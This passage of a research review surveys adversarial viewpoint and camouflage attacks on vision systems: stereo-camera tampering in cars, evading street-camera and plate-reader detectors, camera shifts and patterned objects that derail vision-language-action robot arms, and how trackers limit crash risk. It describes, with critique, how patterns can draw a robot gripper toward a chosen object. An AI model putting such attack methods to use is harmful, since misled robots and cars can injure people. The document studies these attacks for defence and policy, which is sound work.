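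A second camera doesn't necessarily protect against tampering. He et al. scratched one half of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. Where the scratch caused a streak in the image, the system reported a surface as about 2 m away when it was 21 m away. The clean half did not correct the error, because the stereo calculation needs matching points from both images.

### From the test site to the road

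The evidence for the third condition is strongest for the stereo attack, which made a real vehicle brake. The test was at a controlled facility, where the researchers could choose the vehicles, lighting and timing. An attacker on a public road would have much less control and would need to target a vehicle that uses stereo cameras to measure distance.

The evidence on tampering with a single camera supports a more limited conclusion, that the optical part of the attack works. He et al. showed that a damaged cover produces wrong distances with a real camera and a real approaching vehicle. Access would depend heavily on who owns the car. Many private cars stand on the street overnight, and few owners inspect their cameras closely. A robotaxi company has staff who clean and service the sensors, and its cars may record anyone who comes near. The attacker also can't choose when the damage takes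 effect, because that depends on a bright light appearing in the right part of the image. This might not bother a vandal, but it would be a serious problem for someone staging a crash for an insurance claim.

The condition remains unproven for the moving illusion. Lyu and colleagues' camouflaged Audi shows that a printed pattern can keep much of its effect on a real car, so a physical version of Ju and colleagues' attack is more plausible. But a pattern that has to shift a vehicle's apparent position by tenths of a metre probably tolerates less distortion than one that only has to hide the vehicle. The attacker would also have to drive or park a conspicuous vehicle near the victim and rely on the victim passing it roughly as the design assumed.

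None of these experiments tested the simplest kind of viewpoint attack, an unaltered object at an awkward angle. A moving car's viewpoint keeps changing, but this may not make it a difficult target, because the angle to a roadside object changes slowly until the car is close. If a van is parked 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the angle changes by only 8 degrees in the six seconds a car doing 50 km/h takes to go from 100 m to 17 m away. It changes quickly only in the last second or so.

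Dong and colleagues found that the ranges of viewing angles at which image classifiers failed were often tens of degrees wide. If a car's detector had a similar range, an attacker would not need to park a van very precisely for the detector to misread it during most of the car's approach. But the van would look small for much of that time, and a detector that misses it at a distance may still recognise it in time for the car to stop. We don't know whether the detectors in current cars have such wide failing ranges, because the published searches mostly used image classifiers. An experiment with a production car on a closed track could answer this without special equipment.

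The moving illusion depends on the viewing angle changing quickly enough to create a false drift. With a parked vehicle, this happens only in roughly the last second before the car passes it. When both vehicles are travelling in the same direction, the angle changes more slowly, so the attacker has more time but less change per frame.

Rehearsal would help with every version of the attack. Someone who owns the same model of car as the victim could test an arrangement on private land, where repeated runs attract no attention. But a software update could change the result before the real attempt, and a driver cannot tell just from seeing the car brake which part of the system made the error.

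Confirmed vehicle security incidents are still largely limited to theft and chip tuning (changing a vehicle's control software to alter its performance), according to the automotive security specialist André Weimerskirch's keynote abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). He also expects that AI may make attacks cheaper and less dependent on expertise. For viewpoint attacks, AI could plausibly help someone write the search software or design a pattern, but it would help much less with reaching a camera unobserved or getting a vehicle into the right position on a road.

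## Security cameras and the angle at which people are seen

A security camera usually stays in one place, so the people walking past it control the angle at which it films them. They can change that angle without equipment, by turning or taking a different path across the street. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects software that detects pedestrians.

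A detector gives every box it draws a confidence score between 0 and 1. The camera's owner sets a threshold, and the system ignores boxes that score below it. Lowering a person's score therefore has a practical effect only if the score drops below the threshold.

### One person from 72 positions

The team filmed one person standing still at distances of 2.5, 5 and 10 m, with the camera 0.6, 1.8 and 2.4 m above the ground. The person stood at eight angles to the camera, which made 72 combinations of distance, height and angle. The team recorded each combination for a minute in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and indoors, then ran five detectors on the recordings.

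In daylight, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 0.99 or 1.0 from every angle. At night, its scores averaged 0.99 when the person faced the camera or directly away from it, but 0.77 when the person stood side-on. The lowest scores, 0.55 and 0.57 for the two sides, came with the camera at 1.8 m and the person 5 m away, where the score from the front was 1.0.

Other detectors behaved differently. In the morning, with the camera at 1.8 m and the person 10 m away, YOLOv3 scored 0.63 from the front and zero from both sides, which presumably means it never found the person from the side. DiffusionDet, a newer design, scored at least 0.95 in 71 of the 72 morning positions. At night, in one arrangement, it scored 0.97 from the front but only 0.42 and 0.45 from the sides. Someone who knows only that a camera "uses AI" therefore can't tell whether standing side-on affects detection.

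The individual scores are rather noisy. With the camera at 2.4 m and the person 5 m away at night, Faster R-CNN scored 0.56 for one side of the person and 1.0 for the other. A person's two sides look much alike, so something else, such as the lighting or the background, probably contributed. The scores are also harder to interpret because Shams and colleagues averaged only the boxes that the detector labelled as a person. A frame in which it found nobody would not lower the average, but a doubtful second box around the same person would.

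Camera height had no consistent effect. At night and at a distance of 2.5 m, Faster R-CNN averaged 0.78 with the highest camera and 0.87 and 0.88 with the two lower ones. At 5 m, the highest camera did best. The experiment also provides little evidence about steep views. A camera at a height of 2.4 m looks down at about 26 degrees on the chest of someone 2.5 m away, while a camera on a 5 m pole looks down at about 37 degrees on someone 5 m away.

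Recognising a particular person is harder than detecting that someone is there, because the software needs details such as the face or clothing. Camera height may well matter more for recognition than for detection. The MOO study of telling cattle apart found that models trained on low views did much worse on high ones. Software trained on eye-level photographs of people could have the same problem with cameras on ceilings or poles, since people's faces, like those of cattle, are hard to see from above.

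### Does it matter where people walk?

For the second part of the study, the team used 17 public recordings, each about four hours long, from fixed cameras at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco. The team averaged the confidence of the detections in each part of the picture and found areas of high and low confidence in all three places, with all five detectors. Viewing angle is only one cause of these differences. Distant people look small, and at Shibuya a pole partly hid people who passed close to the camera.

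A computer then compared paths through the weaker areas with direct paths and random ones. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN, averaged over the 17 recordings.

| | Chosen path | Direct path | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence on the path | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average confidence along the path | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The reductions given in the abstract are 0.09 in the highest confidence and 0.13 in the average confidence. The 0.13 is relative to a random path, which few people take across a street. Relative to walking straight across, the average fell by only 0.07. The reduction in the highest confidence varied widely between scenes, from 0.01 in three of the Shibuya recordings to 0.20 in a daytime recording of Castro Street.

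If an alarm needs only one detection, the highest confidence matters most. A fall from 0.80 to 0.71 would cross a threshold of 0.75, but both values are well above a threshold of 0.5. However, these figures are averages over everyone who passed, and individual scores vary. Suppose the scores at the strongest point on each path have a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure). With a threshold of 0.5, the chance that the detector misses someone there in a single frame rises from about 2% to 8%. With a threshold of 0.75, it rises from 37% to about 60%.

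Someone with a 60% chance of being missed in each frame is still unlikely to get past a camera that takes many pictures. Misses tend to cluster, but a single detection is enough to raise an alarm. Average confidence matters more for a tracker, because lowering it might break the track into pieces without hiding the person.

Nobody walked the paths. The averages also combine people facing in all directions, so they largely leave out the effect of body angle, which was much larger in the single-person test. On the other hand, the pedestrian in this scenario needs footage from the camera and has to know which detector it feeds. Shams and colleagues say that a map made for one detector or time of day doesn't carry over to another. Most people who want to avoid a camera have neither the footage nor the name of the detector, so they would have to guess which path to take, and the average gain is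 small even for someone who has both.

### A threshold that varies by location

The team's countermeasure makes the system less strict in weak areas. It divides the confidence c of each new detection by t, the average confidence in that part of the picture, and caps the result at 1:

corrected confidence = min(1, c / t)

The correction divides a detection's confidence by the average for its area, so a confidence of 0.4 becomes 0.8 where the average is 0.5, but only 0.5 where the average is 0.8. If the threshold is 0.6, the system reports the first detection and ignores the second. This has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and using a threshold of 0.30 in the first area and 0.48 in the second. Because the average is never above 1, the correction never lowers a score. It raises scores almost everywhere, so more false alarms are likely.

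For Faster R-CNN, the correction raised the highest confidence on the chosen paths from 0.71 to 0.80, the same as on direct paths before the correction. But it also raised the highest confidence on direct paths, to 0.86, so choosing a path still lowered it by 0.06. The difference in average confidence between chosen and direct paths grew from 0.07 to 0.09. The correction made people easier to detect on both kinds of path, but it did not remove the advantage of choosing a path.

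To measure the cost, the team picked one area with a person and one without from each sampled frame. These are the average results for three of the detectors:

| Detector | People found, before | People found, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 96% | 19% | 22% |
| SSD | 18% | 72% | 5% | 19% |
| RTMDet | 49% | 93% | 11% | 26% |

SSD and RTMDet improved greatly, but both initially missed so many people that lowering the threshold across the whole picture might have achieved much of the same improvement. Shams and colleagues did not test this simpler method. For Faster R-CNN, their overall measure of how well the detector separates people from background stayed at 0.89, which suggests that the correction reduced missed people mostly by increasing false alarms.

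This trade-off gets worse in places with few people. Faster R-CNN found 3 more people in every 100 and raised 3 more false alarms in every 100 areas without a person. If a camera checks 100 empty areas for every person it sees, it raises 100 extra false alarms for each extra person it finds. The real ratio could be lower, because the test counted any detection that overlapped a supposedly empty area as a false alarm.

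The team used SSD to choose both the areas with people and the empty areas, and nobody checked that the empty ones were empty. Some "false alarms" may therefore have been people whom SSD had missed. For the same reason, the test did not cover people in spots where SSD finds nobody at all, which are the blind spots an owner would most like to fix.

The countermeasure needs a new map for each camera, detector and lighting condition. That seems manageable for one building, but a city with thousands of cameras would have many maps to maintain.

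### The patterned Toyota

In August 2026, a more conspicuous attempt to evade cameras received much wider attention. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, worked with the motoring channel Donut Media to cover the bodywork of a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern, leaving the number plate visible. According to TechSpot, they drove it past a licence-plate camera made by the US company Flock Safety at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. The camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, according to Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026). Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* called the result encouraging but noted that it was a single test.

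A fuller account a month later made the wrap look less effective. Carscoops (2026) reports that the system was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Swearingen says the camera doesn't save a picture if its confidence is below 75%. If he is right, the wrap had to lower the score by more than 15 points. That is well above the average of 9 points that pedestrians gained by choosing a path, although scores from different detectors aren't directly comparable.

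None of these accounts gives the camera's model, its height or the angles from which it saw the car, and none includes a response from Flock to the test. The angles matter because a pattern may work from some directions and fail from others, as Lyu and colleagues' camouflage did in simulation.

Swearingen also says, according to TechSpot, that his system has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, he calls beating a single model "a solved problem for me" but says he is still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once.

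In the Yaris test, Swearingen changed the car's surface and nobody had to choose a special angle, so it was not a viewpoint attack. The pedestrians in the street study changed nothing about themselves and relied entirely on where the camera saw them. This makes their method weaker but much harder to notice. A person taking a slightly odd route looks like any other pedestrian, while the wrapped Yaris would stand out to every police officer who saw it.

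Clothing can be less conspicuous, and one informal test was more successful. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer walked past a consumer security camera made by Imou and went undetected in garments from two brands. A pair of reflective glasses did not prevent the camera's alert. This evidence is limited to one reviewer and one camera, and a detection system that fails in a home camera may do better on the street.

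### Privacy protection or misuse?

Shams and colleagues present evasion as a way for pedestrians to protect themselves. Some street cameras stream footage over the internet without the consent of the people in it, and stored footage can leak. Swearingen similarly argues that people should be able to "opt out of being tracked". He has also said he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track the participants.

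Licence-plate cameras show why people worry about this. American streets have more than 130,000 AI-powered plate readers, according to figures OPB cites from the campaign group DeFlock. In the same story, carried by Michigan Public, Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project says the readers let police look back at where anyone was at a given time. The digital-rights group EFF says a Texas sheriff's office searched data from more than 83,000 cameras for a woman suspected of self-managing an abortion. Mistakes can also harm innocent people. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars the cameras flagged as stolen were false positives.

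The police reply that the cameras find stolen vehicles and missing people. In the story Michigan Public carried, Jeff Potts, head of the Minnesota Chiefs of Police Association, says there is "no question" that plate readers can be very helpful. A preliminary study cited in the story suggests that Flock cameras can deter car theft. A technique that hides a protester's car would hide a stolen one just as well. The camera's owner can't tell the two apart and, if the technique works, may not know there is anything to investigate.

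The case for calling evasion misuse seems weak when someone only chooses where to walk. They break no rule by crossing a public street, alter nobody's property and remain clearly visible to any human who watches the recording. The case is stronger for patterns that hide people or cars from many kinds of software. A hoodie that hides its wearer from a security camera's detector might also hide them from the detector in an approaching car, which would put them in danger. Cluley adds that it is not yet clear whether a patterned wrap on a car could become an offence.

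Some opponents of the cameras are wary of evasion. DeFlock The USA's *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026) discusses shirts printed with imitation number plates, which are meant to make the cameras record false readings. The campaigners warn that relying on the shirts could give people "a false sense of security" and recommend records requests and public comments at local meetings instead.

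Limits on how long police can keep the data would protect everyone who passes a camera, including people who don't know it is there. According to the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, Flock has announced that it is cutting its standard retention period from a month to a week. Police forces can still choose a different period where state or local policy requires it, and a new "Evidence Mode" keeps data for longer when an officer links a search to a case number.

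## Robots that act on what a camera shows

A robot arm that acts on camera images can make a wrong movement when its software makes an error, whereas the same kind of error in a security camera usually causes a missing alert or a gap in a record. Many arms are also very sensitive to the camera's position because they learn from demonstrations recorded with one camera in one place.

### A turned camera and a missed cup

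*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a robot arm that relies on a camera. Engineers set up a camera by a table, steer the arm by remote control through 50 to 100 examples, and train an existing vision-language-action model further on the recordings. Because the camera never moves, a cup at a given spot on the table always appears at the same spot in the image. The model can therefore link image positions to arm movements without working out where the camera is.

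Suppose the camera faces a cup from 1 m away and its images are 256 pixels wide, so that each pixel covers about 0.4 cm near the cup. In the demonstrations, a cup that appeared 10 pixels further left was about 4 cm further left on the table, and the model learnt to reach 4 cm further left. Somebody then knocks the camera 5 degrees to the right. The cup has not moved, but it appears about 21 pixels further left, so the model sends the gripper about 9 cm too far left. If the cup is 7 cm wide and the gripper opens to 8 cm, an error of more than half a centimetre is enough to spoil the grasp.

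The image contains clues that the camera has turned, since the table edge has shifted too. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that models often infer the camera's position from a fixed background, but this shortcut fails when the camera or the workspace changes.

Moving the robot can cause a similar miss. If the base moves 5 cm and the camera stays on its tripod, the cup looks the same, so the arm makes its usual movement and misses it by 5 cm. This is not strictly a viewpoint error, because the camera has not moved relative to the cup. On a mobile robot that carries its own camera, moving the base changes both the view and what the arm can reach.

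*Mobi-π* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect in five simulated kitchen tasks by displacing the robot's base at random. It recorded the success rate over 150 attempts at each size of displacement and fitted a curve to the results. For turning a stove knob, the most sensitive task, displacements with a standard deviation of 3.1 cm halved the success rate. About a third of those displacements would be larger than 3.1 cm along any one direction, and the other four tasks tolerated more, so the result does not support a general rule that a 3 cm displacement halves success. In tests with a real robot, people who did not know how it had been trained drove it to where they thought it would work best. They got close to the right objects, but the robot still often failed.

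### How far success falls

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks that many models complete more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven features of these tasks one at a time: the layout of the objects, the external camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. They tested ten models, some of which are variants of the same design.

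| Model | Success, original tasks | Success, camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all task sets | 97.6% | 57.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 4.0% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% |

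Moving the camera lowered performance the most, by an average of 62 percentage points. Changing the arm's starting position lowered it by 60 points, and image noise by 40. A second camera on the arm's wrist helped OpenVLA-OFT considerably, because the wrist camera's position on the arm stayed the same.

Fei and colleagues also found signs that models had memorised movements. When the researchers named a different object in the instruction, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original one.

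Not all of the camera changes seem "modest", as the abstract calls them. Some doubled the camera's distance from the scene, and others moved the camera up to 75 degrees around it. The smallest kind only turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports the three kinds separately for a model trained on a single camera position. The model's success rate fell from 91.1% to 1.1% when the distance changed, to 13.2% when the camera moved around the scene, and to 45.7% when it only turned. Training with paired views raised the rate across all three to 87.2%.

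Even a small turn of the camera can halve a model's success rate, but some models are affected much less. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) found no overall drop in success rate from its mildest camera turn in simulated household tasks, although some attempts went from success to failure and others from failure to success.

Some evidence also comes from real robots. In experiments for *OA-WAM* (2026), researchers moved a robot's external camera and turned it by 10 or 15 degrees, running 20 trials per task. Their own model lost 20 percentage points on one task and 30 on the other, while the comparison models lost 35 to 50.

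Newer models still have this weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026), which predicts both the robot's actions and how the scene will change, completed 87.8% of all LIBERO-Plus tasks but only 60.9% of those with a moved camera.

An attacker might also move the camera while the robot is working. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, compared the same camera shift before the start and partway through a task, when the gripper had come within 18 cm of an object. They ran each of three models on 1,000 cases:

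| Model | Camera not moved | Moved before the start | Moved during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

Moving the camera late in a task did slightly less harm, probably because the arm had already done part of the job. The choice of model mattered far more, so someone who turns a camera without knowing which model the robot runs could stop nearly every task or almost none.

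### Random shifts and worst-case search

All these camera tests used preset or random shifts. An attacker could instead search for the most damaging shift, as ViewFool does for image classifiers.

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent for robots, but it rotates the objects instead of moving the camera. This changes the viewpoint on those objects but not on the rest of the scene. The search, which doesn't need the model's weights, tries 10 sets of rotation angles in each of 50 rounds and concentrates on the most damaging ones. It scores each set by how far the robot's arm departs from its normal movements, with a large bonus if the task fails.

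The model π0.5 failed 4% of the time on the original tasks, 35% with random rotations and 86% with the rotations that the search found. For OpenVLA, the figures were 24%, 56% and 83%. As with ViewFool, it would be fairer to compare the rotations from the search with the worst of 500 random ones.

Some of these failures may not be perception errors. The search could put an object in any orientation, including on its side, and a cup on its side needs a different grasp even if the model recognises it. Random rotations also produce physically awkward positions, but a search that rewards failure will produce them more often.

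The damaging rotations also seem to be quite specific. On one set of tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time with rotations from the distribution the search found. When Liu and colleagues made that distribution ten times wider, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. An attacker would therefore have to place the object with some care. Finding the right position on a real robot would be slow, since 500 attempts at a minute each take more than eight hours. An attacker with a copy of the model and a simulator could find it much more easily.

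No one appears to have published a search for the worst camera pose for a robot arm. *Viewpoint-Agnostic Manipulation Policies with Strategic Vantage Selection* (2025) instead searches for the camera position most useful for training, by measuring success from a grid of test viewpoints. Picking the viewpoint with the lowest success rate would be a crude worst-case search, so such an experiment does not look technically difficult.

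### An object that works from many sides

A camera on a robot's wrist sees a nearby object from a different angle and distance with every movement, so a flat printed pattern meant to mislead the robot soon looks squashed or too small. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, March 2026) presents a patterned 3D object that keeps misleading the robot as the camera moves.

They trained a simulated gripper to reach for a soup can, then calculated a pattern for a mustard bottle standing nearby. The pattern was meant to draw the gripper to the bottle. A computer adjusted it to make this quantity as small as possible:

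(1 − cos θ) + 0.1 · d

Here d is the distance from the gripper's next intended position to the bottle, and θ is the angle between the direction the gripper would point and the direction of the bottle. A further term shifted the network's attention from the can to the bottle. The team used expectation over transformation to average over many viewpoints. They started with distant views, where only broad patches of colour are visible, and added fine detail for closer ones.

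Drawing the gripper toward the bottle also keeps the bottle in view. A pattern designed only to disrupt the normal movement kept the gripper from reaching the can in only 15% of runs, because the gripper recovered once the bottle had left the picture. The full method kept it from reaching the can in 82% of runs and drew it to the bottle in 80%. The attack was weaker at close range, drawing the gripper to the bottle in 62% of runs that started 25 to 36 cm away, compared with 97% of those that started 69 to 80 cm away.

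In a separate comparison by viewing angle, the 3D object attracted the gripper 78% of the time from nearly straight on, and a flat pattern did so 73% of the time. At 70 to 90 degrees, the rates fell to 34% for the object and 11% for the flat pattern. The object works much better than a flat pattern at steep angles, but less well than it does from nearly straight on.

The main version of the attack requires white-box access. The gripper still failed to reach the can in 70 to 78% of runs with three networks that the team had not used to design the pattern. These networks performed the same task in the same simulator, so a commercial robot would probably be harder to fool.

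The team ran the real trials on a Fetch robot with a wrist camera, using a patterned cube and a patterned cylinder. Each object had 30 trials in each of two settings, for a total of 120. The gripper went to the patterned object in 71 trials and failed to reach its proper target in 82. It counted as reaching the target if it came within 10 cm, so the robot did not have to grasp anything. The paper reports no real trials with a plain cube or cylinder, so it is unclear how often the robot would have gone to the wrong object without the pattern.

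The object is view-robust camouflage, not a viewpoint attack, because its pattern still misleads the robot from an ordinary viewpoint. The patterned objects in *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) belong in the same category and made vision-language-action models fail up to 96.7% of the time.

### Who can reach the camera

The third condition is that the attacker can cause the error in front of the real system. This is easier with some robots than with cars, because a robot's external camera may stand on a tripod or shelf within arm's reach, where someone could turn it in a second. Li and colleagues mention bumped tripods and cameras remounted after maintenance as ordinary causes of failure, so a deliberate nudge could easily pass for an accident.

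In a home, family members, guests and cleaners could all touch the camera, though few would have a reason to. A warehouse can keep strangers out, but not its own staff or contractors. Its robots also handle objects from outside, and Lee and colleagues suggest that an attacker could send a patterned object in a shipment without entering the building. Access to a hospital is harder to control because patients and visitors come and go all day. Cameras on the robot are less exposed than one on a tripod, but people can still touch them when the robot stops, and anyone nearby can turn or knock over the objects it handles.

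Causing a failure is much easier than causing a particular one. In the cup example, the direction of the camera's turn determines the direction of the miss, but real models are less predictable. Zhang and colleagues found 106 cases in which X-VLA succeeded when the camera moved during the task but failed when it moved before the start. In 74 of those failures, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object. An attacker who wants the arm to hit something specific could not rely on a simple offset.

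A turned camera affects every task in its view, so staff may quickly notice that the robot keeps missing and stop it. A badly placed object may spoil only one grasp, which does less damage but also arouses less suspicion.

### A failed task and a dangerous movement

Nearly all the results above count failed tasks, and most failed tasks are not dangerous. If the gripper misses the cup, someone has to pick it up. In a warehouse, repeated misses could stop a packing line and cost money. In a hospital, if a robot fails to deliver medicine and nobody notices in time, the delay could cause harm.

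A 9 cm error is harmless over an empty table, but it could bring the gripper down on a person's hand next to the cup. The injury would depend on the arm's speed and force, and on what it was holding. Liu and colleagues saw jerky, oscillating movements in their real-robot tests and warned that these could endanger people. They did not measure how often such movements would hit someone, and an 86% failure rate does not mean an 86% chance of a dangerous movement.

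Lee and colleagues' object is more worrying because the attacker chooses where the arm goes, and could put the object beside a person or a pan of hot oil. In real-world trials the gripper often approached the object, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether the robot would keep going with a person in the way.

The fifth condition is usually the hardest to meet for an attacker who only wants to stop the robot. Anyone who can turn the camera can probably also cover it or unplug the robot. Either would stop the robot more reliably but look less like an accident.

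## When a recognition error leads to a crash

The fourth condition for harm is that the rest of the system doesn't correct or compensate for the error. A car takes many pictures of an object before reaching it. It may also have a tracker, other sensors, stored sign positions and a cautious planner. Any of these can prevent harm, but some can also prolong the error.

### How long an object must stay unseen

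At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 m in half a second and needs about 16 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². Suppose the software and brakes take half a second to respond. The car must then detect a stationary obstacle in its lane at least 23 m away. Braking can no longer prevent a collision if the obstacle stays unseen for

t = (D − v·r − v² / 2a) / v

Here D is the distance at which the detector would normally first find the obstacle, v is the speed, r is the response delay and a is the deceleration. If D is 30 m, t is about 0.5 seconds. It rises to about 1.9 seconds at 50 m and 4.1 seconds at 80 m. Late braking still helps, since a car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking 10 m from the obstacle hits it at about 31 km/h.

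An adversarial viewpoint could persist as a car approaches an obstacle, because the angle to an obstacle one metre to the side of the camera's path changes by less than 1.5 degrees between 50 m and 23 m away.

A tracker helps only if the detector found the obstacle earlier. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list the settings of several trackers. The one in Autoware, an open-source driving system, starts a track after three detections in a row and deletes it after five misses in a row, which take a quarter of a second at 20 frames per second. Another keeps a track through 40 misses, or two seconds, which would give the car time to start braking.

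*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

The software can also respond slowly when an object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a vehicle ahead vanishing from the lidar data for more than 0.4 seconds. On highways, this led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

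### Detection accuracy and driving safety

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues found that an attack can ruin a detector's accuracy without making the driving less safe, and vice versa. They attacked two detectors that use stereo cameras, then gave the detections from 600 recorded scenes to a planner. Their safe driving rate is the share of scenes in which the planner found a path that hit nothing.

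Tiny changes to every pixel cut the average precision of one detector, DSGN, from 70.9% to 22.0% on the easiest objects, but the safe driving rate for staying in lane hardly changed (from 95.8% to 96.0%). Most of the new errors were detections of nonexistent objects at the roadside, out of the car's way. A small patch resembling a printed one lowered the precision of the other detector, Stereo R-CNN, only from 56.5% to 53.2%, but cut the safe driving rate from 95.3% to 80.1%. The rate fell to 54.7% when the patch was in the part of the image the car was heading towards.

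Very little of this drop came from collisions. With the patch at a random position, the share of planned paths that hit something rose only from 1.1% to 1.4%, while the share of scenes in which the planner found any path fell from 96.4% to 81.2%. A real car without a path would probably stop. The study tested single moments with no tracker and a goal only 15 m away. It is therefore better evidence for the decoupling than for any particular crash rate.

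Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed printed stop signs on a real road from 45 m to 4 m away and measured how often four detectors missed them in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output at the same rates. The simulated car had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

The team tested five combinations of published attack and detector. The most successful made the detector miss the sign in 71% of frames, averaged over distance. None made the car cross the stop line at 40, 48 or 56 km/h, because the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car came within braking distance of the line.

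The 71% figure is misleading because most of the average comes from distances beyond 20 m, where the detector, YOLOv2, never found an ordinary sign either. By the same calculation, an ordinary sign would score 66%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work between the point where the detector normally first finds the sign and the point where the car can no longer stop. The table shows the results of ten runs at each speed. A dash marks speeds left out because the car did not reliably stop even for an ordinary sign.

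| Detector | Frames missed, original attack | Frames missed, redesigned | Stop line crossed, redesigned (40 / 48 / 56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% | 88% | 100% / – / – |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 70% | 40% / 100% / – |
| YOLOv5 | 41% | 62% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

The 10% required a further adjustment to the pattern. With a moderate rise in missed frames, the attack went from always failing to often succeeding, because the extra misses came at the right distances.

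One of the original attacks did make the car cross the line in half of runs at 56 km/h, with Autoware's tracker settings and gentler braking of 3.4 m/s². Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack works better. In a separate test, an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. The comparison did not include an ordinary T-shirt.

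The simulation may also have overstated the tracker's effectiveness, because it drew each miss at random, whereas real misses cluster at particular angles. If a detector finds a sign in 90.4% of frames and its misses are random, it has only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of missing the sign in any given five consecutive frames.

### Signs that commercial cars store

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early success on the road, with altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader. A broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), written for the NDSS 2025 security conference, gave a much less alarming result. It covered four car models from 2023 and 2024. The team tried three published attacks meant to hide stop signs or speed limits, each prepared on two public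 detectors. Since not every car reads both kinds of sign, this made 30 combinations.

The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same car model in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have. The team did not test whether a car would drive through a junction.

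Three of the four models stored a sign and its position after detecting it. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still displayed it at the right place. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed throughout the approach, whereas a false sign needs to work only once. If the approach has m stretches and the attack works in each with probability x, the chances are

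hidden sign: xᵐ  false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five stretches of the approach, it has a 3% chance of hiding a sign, which requires success in all five, and a 97% chance of faking one, which requires success in at least one. In an estimate based on this reasoning, one hiding attack that worked in 57% of frames would work in only 6.6% of approaches, even if the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

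But storage doesn't fully explain the failures. Every attack failed on the one car that doesn't store signs, but the two successful attacks were on a car that does. For safety, the researchers drove at only 8 km/h, which gave each car over 20 seconds to detect a sign from 50 m away, compared with under four at 48 km/h. The formula for hidden signs also treats the stretches as independent, which they wouldn't be if the software misread an angled sign all the way.

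Storing the signs a car has detected would help little against a badly placed truck, because the car would have no earlier correct detection of the truck to fall back on. It could also help an attacker with a lenticular sign, because the false picture might need to be visible for only a second for the car to store it.

### End-to-end driving models

The systems in these older studies had a separate detector, and a tracker could filter out its errors. Many newer driving models have no such tracker, so any protection has to come from the model itself or from rules applied to its output.

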